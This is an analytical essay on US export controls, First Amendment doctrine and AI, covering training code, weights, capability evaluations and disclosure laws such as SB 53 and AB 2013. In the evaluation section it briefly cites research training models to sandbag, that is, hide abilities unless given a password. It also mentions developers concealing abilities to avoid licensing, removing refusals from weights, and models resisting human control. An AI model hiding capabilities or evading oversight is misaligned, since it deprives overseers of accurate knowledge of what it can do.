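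Training settings and data recipes help the recipient avoid failed attempts. The settings include the size of each training step and how it shrinks over time, and the recipe covers which texts to use, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them. Raw text is easier to get, since one public collection, FineWeb, has about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). But a recipient with a complete recipe still has to pay for the chips. The research institute Ai2 published the code, data and checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models in November 2025. It estimated the cost of training the largest, which has 32 billion weights, at about $2.75 million.

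Some of the skill in training large models is hard to write down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. An engineer who has kept such a run going knows things that aren't in the papers, and takes that knowledge to the next employer.

The company Thinking Machines reported in September 2025 that adapters can match full retraining in reinforcement learning. 4E091 would probably have covered an adapter for a controlled closed model, because an adapter consists of learned values. It would have exempted most adapters for open models, the kind that outsiders can use.

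### Controlled and uncontrolled know-how

The EAR does not cover papers and code that a laboratory has published, or unpublished results that qualify as fundamental research. Most of what remains is technology or software in the legal sense, but that alone does not make it controlled.

According to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, BIS controls technology "required" to develop, produce or use an item on the control list, as each category of the list provides. Elsewhere, the EAR limit "required" technology to the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. Suppose a company trains a neural network to process signals in a listed sonar. The unpublished settings that bring the sonar up to its controlled sensitivity are probably controlled, but an engineer can explain to a foreign colleague how training works in general without revealing anything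 controlled.

A general-purpose chatbot is not on the Commerce Control List, so unpublished methods for training one are presumably EAR99 and mostly need no licence. They were probably uncontrolled even while 4E091 was in force, because that entry covered only model weights and the Bureau of Industry and Security created no entry for training code. China's Announcement No. 48, by contrast, covers source code and know-how as well as weights.

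An Indian researcher in San Francisco can therefore read a laboratory's training code today without a deemed-export licence. If BIS put the code on the list, the laboratory might need a licence before she opened the file or heard a colleague explain it. The exclusion for object code would not help much, because engineers write most training scripts in Python and normally run the source code directly, so there is no compiled version to give her instead.

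The June 2026 order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from only the two models it named, so a Canadian engineer could have kept writing training code for the next model but not used Fable 5. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could exclude the researchers needed to fix a safety problem and would make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent. A control on training code would do more damage, because writing that code is much of these researchers' work.

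Before controlling an emerging technology under section 4817 of the 2018 export statute, officials must consider its development abroad, the control's effect on its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, uses these factors to argue that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Her argument is strong for ordinary training code, which foreign laboratories already write themselves, but weaker for a secret method that halves the cost of training. Such a method would save a rival 70 million dollars on the run described above and would save money on every later model too.

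### The 2020 control on satellite-image software

The one clear US precedent for controlling training code is narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created ECCN 0D521 on 6 January 2020, with immediate effect. The entry covered geospatial imagery software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network (a type suited to images) to automate the analysis of such imagery and of point clouds, which are sets of measured positions that map a surface.

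The software also had to have four features. To find a certain missile launcher in satellite pictures, for example, it would have to provide a graphical interface in which an analyst marks examples of launchers and of other things. It would then have to adjust the launcher pictures to a common scale, colour and direction, train the network to detect launchers, and use the trained network to find them in new images by matching their rotational pattern.

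A program that lacked even one of these features was probably outside the entry, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company could therefore have sold a program that used typed commands instead of a graphical interface, even if it found launchers just as well. General tools for training neural networks were not specially designed for satellite images, and published software stayed outside the EAR under the usual exclusion.

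Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS reviewed applications case by case. The only licence exception was for the US government. Foreign staff got no exemption like the one in the 2025 rule on weights, so an American company needed a licence to show the source code to an engineer from France.

0D521 covered the training program but not the weights. A weight file alone has no graphical interface, so it could not meet the description, and BIS left the corresponding heading for technology, 0E521, empty. In 2025 BIS controlled weights but not the training program. Both choices made sense, given how the two kinds of model are made. Someone with the satellite software can cheaply train detectors for tanks, aircraft or other objects, so the program is worth more than any one set of weights. Most of the expense of a large language model is in the training run that produces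 its weights.

The control on satellite software has almost certainly lapsed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put the software in a temporary series, where an item stays for one year. BIS can grant two one-year extensions if the government has proposed a multilateral control. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in time, but the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and limited discussion in 2021. The second extension ran until 6 January 2023. For a further extension, the Under Secretary who heads BIS would have had to find that it served national security or foreign policy, and BIS would have had to publish that finding.

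The entry still appears in the regulations, which can mislead readers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as it stood in June 2026, lists 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99, unless BIS reissues the control or moves the software to another entry. Its latest recorded amendment is from January 2022. The same table still lists an epoxy resin whose date passed in November 2016. Cremean describes existing US controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight AI. Even those controls had little practical effect by the time she wrote.

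### Papers, scripts and trade secrets as speech

A research paper has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, because people write it for other people to read. A paper by Google's engineers should have the same protection as one by a professor, since courts give less protection mainly to advertising, and a newspaper keeps full protection even though its owner sells it for profit. That protection is one reason classifying private AI research would be so hard to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, but they are too cautious in saying that courts might give commercial research less protection.

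Architecture descriptions, settings and data recipes are similar to papers, since engineers read and discuss them. Training scripts are in much the same legal position as the encryption code in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Under the Third Circuit's newer test, the publisher must show that the regulated use of the code communicates ideas. Karpathy could do that easily, because he wrote nanochat partly to teach a course. A company that sends a script to its Singapore office to start a training run would find that much harder.

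Checkpoints are weights saved during training, and their claim to be scientific communication is usually as weak as that of finished weights. The one exception is checkpoints released for research. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models with 154 checkpoints each, so that others could study how abilities develop during training. Few people want to use a half-trained model as a chatbot, so these checkpoints can have a better claim than finished weights, which most people download to use.

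A laboratory's most valuable methods are often trade secrets, and courts sometimes order people not to reveal trade secrets. In 2003 the California Supreme Court considered such an order against Andrew Bunner, who had posted DeCSS, the DVD program from *Corley*. It held that the order would not violate the First Amendment if the program revealed a trade secret and Bunner had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly. The next year an appeals court lifted the order because so many people had copied the program that the owners had not shown the secret was still secret.

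That case would be of limited help to a government that wants to suppress a training method. Trade secret law protects an owner against people who take or leak the secret, but anyone who independently discovers the same method is free to publish it. A licensing rule would also bind the independent discoverer. The government can already prosecute theft under other laws. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

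A company may also want to sell a secret method privately to one foreign customer. That sale would be closer to *Edler*, which concerned missile know-how for French companies, than to *Bernstein*. If BIS listed the method, the company would have a weak First Amendment defence.

### Code that no person has read

An AI agent may write a training script, correct its own mistakes and start the run without any engineer opening the file. As with a model's answers, whether the EAR control the script does not depend on who wrote it. Whether anyone reads the script does matter for deemed exports, because a foreign employee who only tells the agent to begin has probably not inspected the code.

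Private code that nobody has read has almost no claim to be speech under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein* found object code unprotected because it is meant for a compiler, not a person. The court in fact left that question open, but the reasoning fits this script well, because no person wrote it to say anything or has learned anything from it.

The answer changes if the laboratory posts the script, because programmers can then read it and learn how the model was made. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit asked whether code conveys information that people can understand. No one at the laboratory needs to have read the script, just as a library that scans old letters and puts them online is publishing speech even if no librarian has read them.

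Unlike the letters, the posted script has no human author. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that US copyright law requires one, and a government lawyer might argue that free speech law should too. But copyright law determines who owns a work, not whether the government may suppress it. Anyone may publish *Hamlet*, for example, even though nobody owns its copyright. The better argument for protecting the script is that readers have a right to receive it, although courts have not settled whether that right covers material with no human speaker.

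The opposite rule would also be hard to apply. Engineers and AI agents often edit the same file, sometimes the same line, and a court would have to work out who wrote what before deciding whether the government may require a licence. It would be simpler to ask whether people use the published code to communicate.

### A script that reproduces the weights

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these random numbers, so a script that fixes the seed can in principle produce the same weights every time. In practice, large runs rarely repeat exactly, because rounding makes a total depend on the order of additions, which can vary between runs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000 after rounding, so the total is 0. Engineers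 can force thousands of chips to add in a fixed order, but this usually slows the run.

Suppose a laboratory does this for Model A, the earlier hypothetical with 700 billion weights and slightly more than $10^{26}$ training operations. The weight file is 1.4 terabytes. The script and its settings are 20 kilobytes, 70 million times smaller. All the training data are public. If 4E091 were still in force, the laboratory would need a licence to send the weights to an Indian company, but it is less obvious whether it should need one to send the script.

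The argument for requiring a licence treats the script as a compressed archive of the weights. Sending the weights in an ordinary compressed archive would not avoid the licence requirement, because the recipient could unpack it. The script can also be unpacked, though doing so takes about 70 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish in 29 days and would then have a bit-for-bit copy of the restricted file.

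But a text can determine something without revealing it. If a mathematician multiplies two secret prime numbers, each a thousand digits long, and publishes the product, the product determines both primes. Nobody would say that the mathematician has published the primes, because no known method could recover them from the product in a useful time. By the same reasoning, a laboratory cannot claim to have "published" its weights under section 734.7 by posting the training script, since the public still cannot get the weights without paying for the training run.

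The script would have needed no licence under the wording of 4E091, because it contains no learned values. BIS could have added an entry for code required to produce controlled weights, which would clearly have covered this script. But such an entry would have stopped few of the people BIS worried about. A terrorist group cannot pay for 70 million chip-hours. A government that can pay for them could train a comparable model with its own script, so it would gain only a tested recipe from this one.

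Reproducing a model's ability also doesn't require an exact copy of its weights. If someone changes the seed in the training script from 1 to 2, the script produces entirely different weights but a model of about the same ability. An official who wants to keep that ability out of foreign hands would have to control the training method. The method can also be written in English, and an AI agent could turn a good enough description back into code. A rule covering the method would then apply to research papers, where the First Amendment claim is strongest and the recipient has the most work left to do.

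Controlling the weights does not require controlling the training script. The script can determine the same numbers, but the weights also contain the result of $140 million of computation. A rule that restricts weights and chips but not scripts is coherent, because it covers both the completed computation and the means of repeating it. Officials could still restrict a private transfer of the script to a foreign military laboratory, as they could with other technical help.

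This line depends on the price of computing. The checkpoints in the table show that the change is gradual. Someone who receives the script with a checkpoint saved 99% of the way through training has to pay for only 1.4 million dollars of chip time. If chips and methods improved until the whole run cost 1,000 dollars, posting the script would be almost the same as posting the weights. The government could then argue, as the studios did in *Corley*, that very little separates publication from use. The script would be as readable as before, so the argument that it is speech would not change, but the government would have a stronger reason to restrict it.

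## Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Laboratories publish some of their evaluations and share drafts with foreign staff, outside testers and governments. Most of this material is ordinary scientific information, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may contain instructions for making one.

### The four parts of an evaluation

Suppose a company tests whether its model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. It asks the model 500 questions, and experts grade the replies. The evaluation has four parts: the score, a report on the method, the questions with their correct answers, and the software that gets the model's best performance.

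People can learn something about a model from a score of 62%, but the score doesn't give them a new skill. A criminal might use it to choose a model, much as a burglar might use a review of door locks. Testers sometimes also withhold the subject of a test. The Law Reform Institute found that leading models would give out military technical data, but it did not reveal which categories of weapon it had tested. According to Just Security, it didn't want to show people where to look.

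A report on an evaluation's methods explains how the testers chose the questions, how many attempts the model had, and whether its safeguards were on. Readers need these details to judge the model's score, so the report has much the same First Amendment protection as a research paper. But if it reprints the prompts that defeated the safeguards, it begins to supply readers with a capability.

The answer key to a realistic test of whether a model can help make a dangerous virus partly explains how to make one. Testers can avoid this by asking about related but less dangerous knowledge. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, after filtering out sensitive material. Anyone can use the set, but a high score on it is weaker evidence that a model could help with a real weapon than a high score on a realistic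 test would be.

The software matters because a language model on its own only produces text. A program around it can run the commands it writes, show it the errors and let it try again. John Yang and colleagues reported in *SWE-agent* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo, with the same weights, fixed 12.5% of a set of real software problems with tools of this kind but only 1.3% when a simpler program just fetched files for it. A company that posts a program for testing a model's hacking skills may therefore give everyone who has the model a better hacking tool. Programmers can read the source code, so it probably counts as speech under *Junger*, but *Corley* suggests that a law aimed at what the code does would get only intermediate scrutiny.

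### Export rules on biological tests

An evaluation's unpublished questions and answers can be controlled technology, but a score is not, because nobody needs a score to grow a virus. The Commerce Control List covers many pathogens and toxins, along with the technology required to produce them. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin as examples. The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the technical data about them.

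Evaluation software can fall under its own entry, ECCN 4D004, which covers programs specially designed to generate, deliver or control "intrusion software". Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences. A general program for running AI agents is not specially designed for that, but one that makes a model write and launch attacks might be. Publishing the program would take it out of the EAR, but sending it privately to a foreign tester could require a licence.

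The deemed-export rule makes this a problem inside the United States too. If an American tester in Washington emails controlled results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the email counts as an export to Britain. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and that laboratories also rely on outside testers such as the British government's AI institute. Laboratories want to finish testing in weeks, but a first licence can take a month or more. A company can delay its model, restrict the testing to Americans or risk penalties. It might also test less, which would defeat the purpose of rules against biological weapons.

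The EAR are less restrictive than this suggests. A company needs no licence to share certain biological technology with members of the Australia Group, 43 participants that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. Most of the experts in the article's examples come from members such as Britain, Canada and the EU countries. Another exception covers some biodefence work with foreign governments, and BIS can issue licences that last several years. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a laboratory whose foreign staff come mainly from Australia Group countries may need nothing more.

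The ITAR are much stricter. They exempt some transfers to Canada, Britain and Australia, but not information about controlled biological agents. A British employee might therefore work on ricin questions without a licence but need the State Department's authorisation to discuss weaponised anthrax.

Americans also may not knowingly provide a service that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere. A researcher who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good-faith testing does not assist a weapons programme. They are surely right, but BIS has not confirmed it, and the penalties include prison.

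Under one proposal, the agencies would first issue guidance confirming that good-faith biosecurity tests do not break the rule on Americans' conduct, explaining which licences to use, and guaranteeing quick decisions. They would then create an exception for approved organisations in the EAR and a matching one in the ITAR. Those organisations would have to screen their staff, keep records and submit to audits, and could share material only with people from low-risk countries.

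The guidance would take few resources and should come first. The exception would help most under the ITAR, since the EAR already let laboratories share much of this material with people from allied countries. In October 2025, OpenAI made a broader request to the White House for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have responded publicly to either proposal.

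### Nuclear tests and classified answers

A realistic test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge is harder to share because its answers may be restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act, the law at issue in the hydrogen bomb case. An export licence does not solve this problem, because access to the data requires a security clearance and a need to know. A company with no cleared staff cannot write the test because it does not know the right answers.

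The government therefore has to do part of the work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024. It tested Anthropic's models and gave the company a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates questions about nuclear weapons from questions about nuclear power or medicine. In August 2025 the company reported that the filter caught about 95% of the weapons questions in a trial with artificial prompts. Anthropic could publish that score without revealing the classified knowledge behind the list.

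Test scores can reveal classified answers if the government gives out too many of them. Suppose an agency marks a laboratory's answers to 500 classified questions, each with four options. If it marks every question separately, the laboratory needs at most three attempts at each one, so it can work out the whole answer key from 1,500 marks. Giving only the total is safer, but the laboratory could still change one answer at a time and see how the total changes, so the agency would also have to limit the number of attempts.

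A model might produce classified information even in a test that uses no classified material. Restricted data are "born secret", meaning they are classified from the moment they are created, so a model might produce some for a tester who has never had a clearance. The tester could not easily find out whether this had happened, because an official who confirmed that a weapon design was correct might be revealing classified information. A cautious laboratory would stop the test and avoid circulating the answer.

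Foreign partners have even less access. The United States has shared nuclear weapons information with Britain under a 1958 agreement, but that agreement is between governments and does not entitle a British employee in San Francisco to see the information. Sharing some unclassified nuclear know-how also requires authorisation under the Energy Department's own export rules.

### Laws that require publication

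States have begun to require developers to publish some of their test results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model above the threshold, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

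SB 53 does not require developers to publish test questions or elicitation software. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

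These laws compel speech, so a developer could challenge them under the First Amendment. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when the government dictates what someone must say, but they are more lenient about commercial speech such as advertising. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Under this test, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

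*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

Later courts have found controversy in less political subjects. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes decisions against cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, reasoning that the law required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. But the court upheld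 a local rule about radiation warnings for mobile phones.

Under these precedents, a state can more safely require a developer to disclose test results than judgements about risk. It is a fact that a model answered 310 of 500 questions correctly, but experts may disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk, as they do about whether glyphosate causes cancer. SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgements. A developer's published framework resembles the "existing" content policies that the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could make social media companies disclose, while the risk assessments look more like the reports on risks to children. California could answer that a developer assessing its own product is not judging anyone else's speech. That distinction is fair if the danger is an automated cyberattack, but less clear if the danger lies in what the model tells its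 users.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The leading case concerns training data rather than capability tests. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether any of it is copyrighted or personal. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he was reluctant to use *Zauderer* when the law was not aimed at misleading advertising. He chose the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, an earlier advertising case, which asks whether the law requires more than it needs to. The ruling is only a limited victory for California because, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Bernal thought it was too early to say whether the law passes this test and saw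 "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

xAI also argued that the law would take its trade secrets. The court accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but PPC Land reports that xAI had not identified its own precisely enough. A developer who objected to publishing a test would have an easier time with this argument, since it could point to particular questions or a particular program.

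xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls the required summaries "classic commercial speech". On 18 November xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* If the Ninth Circuit limits *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, California will have a harder time defending SB 53 as well.

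### The METR redactions

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

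Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

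A rival may learn a great deal from these measurements of Anthropic's own progress, even though measurements would normally seem safer than answer keys or programs. If it knew what was holding Anthropic back, it could avoid the same problem, and if it knew which methods were improving fastest, it could spend its chips on them. A measurement can save years of work, as the American physicists who withheld their result on graphite understood. A rival would learn little about how to build a model from a score for the model's knowledge of viruses.

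That value does not make the redacted evidence an artifact. Like a good scientific paper, it helps only researchers who read it, understand it and act on it. A newspaper that lawfully obtained the evidence would have a strong First Amendment right to print it. Export law probably does not restrict the evidence today, but if BIS listed training methods, a laboratory might need a licence to show it to a foreign evaluator.

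In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give a House of Commons committee the full report, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible but also convenient, since a company has commercial reasons to keep its methods from competitors.

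The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argues that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee. This answers the worry about competitors well, although every extra reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the report, and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena for existing documents would not make the company publish a statement, so it would mostly avoid the questions raised by *Zauderer*.

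### Using capability to decide which weights to control

Governments can also use evaluations to decide which weights need a licence. The 2025 entry for model weights did this to a small extent, because one of its exemptions depended on the best open model, which officials needed benchmarks to identify. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order went further, responding to officials' worries about what Anthropic's models could do, but the department gave no test score that would have triggered the order.

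A score that decides whether a company needs a licence has to be more reliable than one that helps customers choose a product. Suppose the law requires a licence for any model that gets at least 70% on a virus test, and a model would get 66% if testers could ask it every relevant question. On a random sample of 200 questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

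or 3.3 percentage points. The model would reach 70% by luck about one time in eight. With 2,000 questions it would almost never do so, but experts would have to write another 1,800. Many of those questions would contain controlled technology, so the export rules would limit who could help write them.

The law would also have to specify how many attempts the model gets. If it succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

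$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The second figure is the relevant one for hacking, because a hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked. Someone following a model's advice on a virus may not be able to tell good instructions from bad and cannot easily try 100 sets of them, so 5% is closer to the real danger in that case.

Testers should also evaluate downloadable weights differently from a hosted model. A provider can keep filters on a hosted model, so its score may fairly reflect them. People who download weights can remove refusals and train the model further, so testers should do the same before scoring it. They should give it good software as well, or they will underestimate what others can get from it. Further training might also reveal abilities that a developer had hidden to avoid a licence. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide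 particular abilities unless the user supplied a password.

METR's work shows that experts can disagree about a model's capabilities even without any deception. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The disagreement was narrow. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might be higher.

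The measurements were too uncertain to settle such a small difference. METR's main benchmark analysis estimated a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable choices produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Whether a licensing rule with a threshold of exactly two applied would therefore depend largely on who did the analysis. Softer evidence, such as staff surveys, is even less reliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

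Experts can check a model's answers on tests of knowledge about viruses or skill at hacking, so these tests are better candidates for a legal threshold than tests of whether a model might resist human control, which are not ready for that use. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that testing for such resistance has no settled methods, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has just trained its models to do well on the tests.

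A workable rule would make the method and the threshold public, keep the dangerous questions secret, and require a second test by different experts whenever a score came close to the threshold. A judge could examine the questions in private if the developer challenged the result. The testers would also need their own legal right of access. METR worked at Anthropic with the company's permission, and it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.
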